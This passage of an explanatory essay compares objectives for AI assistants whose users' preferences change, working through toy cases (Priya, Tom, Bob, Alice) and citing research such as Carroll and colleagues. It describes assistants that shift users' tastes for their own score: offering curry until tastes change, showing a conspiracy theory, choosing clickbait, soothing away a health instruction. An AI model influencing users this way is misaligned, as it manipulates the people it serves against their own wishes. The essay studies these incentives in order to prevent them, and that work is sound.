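An example with two users over ten Fridays shows how the objectives differ. Each user always accepts the curry if the assistant offers it. They score an offer at +3 when they favour curry and −2 when they would rather cook, and they give a score of 0 when the assistant makes no offer.

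- Priya wants to cook. Three weeks of offers would turn her into a curry lover, but without them she would go on wanting to cook.
- Tom loves curry. Without offers, he would come to prefer cooking after three weeks, but regular offers would keep him loving curry.

| Objective | Offers to Priya | Offers to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Every Friday | Every Friday |
| Final | Every Friday | Every Friday |
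| Initial | None | Every Friday |
| Natural shifts | None | The first three Fridays |
| Myopic | None | Every Friday |
| ParetoUD | None | None |

Under the real-time objective, offering Priya the curry every week scores 3 × (−2) + 7 × 3 = 15, so it beats silence. Under the final objective, the score rises to 10 × 3 = 30 because her earlier preference for cooking doesn't count. The initial objective protects her plan to cook, but it also means Tom keeps getting the curry, so he never reaches the point where he would have moved on.

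The natural shifts objective seems to work best for both users. But to use it, a company has to estimate what each of them would have wanted without the assistant. It could do this using similar users who received no offers, though the estimate might be wrong for Tom. This objective would also be a poor choice for someone who had asked for help to change. If a user wanted to learn to enjoy cooking but would never manage it alone, the assistant would keep judging dinners by the tastes the user wanted to change.

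The privileged objective is not in the table because its result depends on which preferences the designers choose. If they choose what each user would want on reflection, they still have to decide whether that means reflection before or after the user has eaten curry for ten weeks.

### Why short horizons do not solve the problem

It may be safer to stop the assistant from planning far ahead. With a horizon of five Fridays or fewer, the real-time objective gives it no reason to win Priya over, because even the five-Friday total is 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 0, no better than silence. Carroll and colleagues agree that a shorter horizon can help. It rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve, and it may leave too little time for the benefits to outweigh the initial losses.

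They also consider a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the first after changing to the second. They prove that an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always bring about this change if the person's long-run average real-time score would be higher after it than it could ever be without it.

But some influence works in a single step. Under the final objective, showing Bob one conspiracy theory is enough, because the recommendation is scored by his preferences after he has come to believe it. A system with a short horizon can also miss later harm. Clickbait gets more attention today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that considers only the next click will keep choosing it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

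Tom's case shows a different weakness. The myopic assistant offers him a curry each Friday only because he wants one that evening, but those offers stop his tastes from changing. A shorter horizon removes the incentive to influence a user's tastes on purpose, but the assistant can still influence them by accident.

### Doing only what every version of the user would accept

The last of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, limits the assistant to policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that they score at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among these, the assistant picks a policy that can't be improved under one set of preferences without making it worse under another.

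The rule allows some influence. An assistant could teach Priya to cook if both the Priya who wants to cook and the Priya who wants curry would be glad of it. It could also warn her that the restaurant had raised its prices. But it could never offer her the curry, because the Priya who wants to cook would object. Bob's ordinary self would object to even one conspiracy theory, so the rule permits only inaction. The more the possible versions of a person disagree, the less the assistant may do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits nothing useful, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

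In Alice's case, it isn't obvious what doing nothing means. If it means that she gets no fast food, inaction satisfies her earlier preference but not her present one. If it means that the assistant doesn't exist, she would probably order the burger herself, so ordering it for her would leave her no worse off than inaction, even by her earlier standards. Carroll and colleagues intend the second meaning, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to say in practice what would have happened without the system. The rule is less neutral than it looks, because the choice of baseline can decide whether Alice's earlier or present preference governs.

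### Which changes are legitimate

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this rule is too conservative. They argue that all technology influences what people want, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to avoid it. They want an assistant to improve its user's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. One limit restricts conflict between the layers of someone's preferences, from passing urges to long-term values. Another restricts how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back from their final set of preferences.

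The assistant that soothed Alice's worries could satisfy both of these limits, because she no longer feels torn between fast food and her health and is content when she looks back. Judging by her final preferences has the same weakness as the final objective, because it ignores the earlier Alice, who would have been horrified. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and want people's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence. An objection to this assistant would have to rest mostly on those limits. The problem seems to be that the assistant made Alice less worried without making her any healthier.

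An assistant can't always choose between earlier and later preferences by deferring to the better-informed self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can change through drift or by choice as well as through learning. Someone who slowly stops caring about cooking may be no better or worse informed than before. If the assistant just serves whatever the user wants now, it may push their preferences in a direction they would have rejected. So somebody has to decide which kinds of change are legitimate.

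Before an assistant does any of this, it should check that a preference has really changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six of the comparisons were repeated within and across sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

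Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer facts about the patients. Others' choices seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that it can't tell from choices alone why someone changed. If people waver this much over who should get a kidney, one unexpected dinner order is weak evidence of a new preference. Alice gives much clearer evidence when she explicitly withdraws her instruction, though the assistant still can't tell whether the change will last.

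A user's preferences about how their own preferences change could provide some of the missing evidence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that these deserve study, and distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation. One user might say, "I'd like to learn to enjoy cooking", and another, "Don't try to change what I eat." The first permits influence that the second forbids, even if both users would be equally happy with the result. An assistant can also ask about these preferences before it has influenced the user, so its influence can't have shaped the answer. But these preferences can change as well, and Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express them directly.

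Alice could have made her instruction easier to follow by saying how she might cancel it. For example, she could have told the assistant to refuse fast food unless she asked again the next morning. A craving would probably be gone by then, while if she had really changed her mind, she could ask again and would have missed only one burger. If she gave no such rule, the assistant could remind her of the instruction and ask whether she wants to suspend it for tonight or cancel it. She could have the burger either way, but a suspended instruction would still apply the next time she is tempted.
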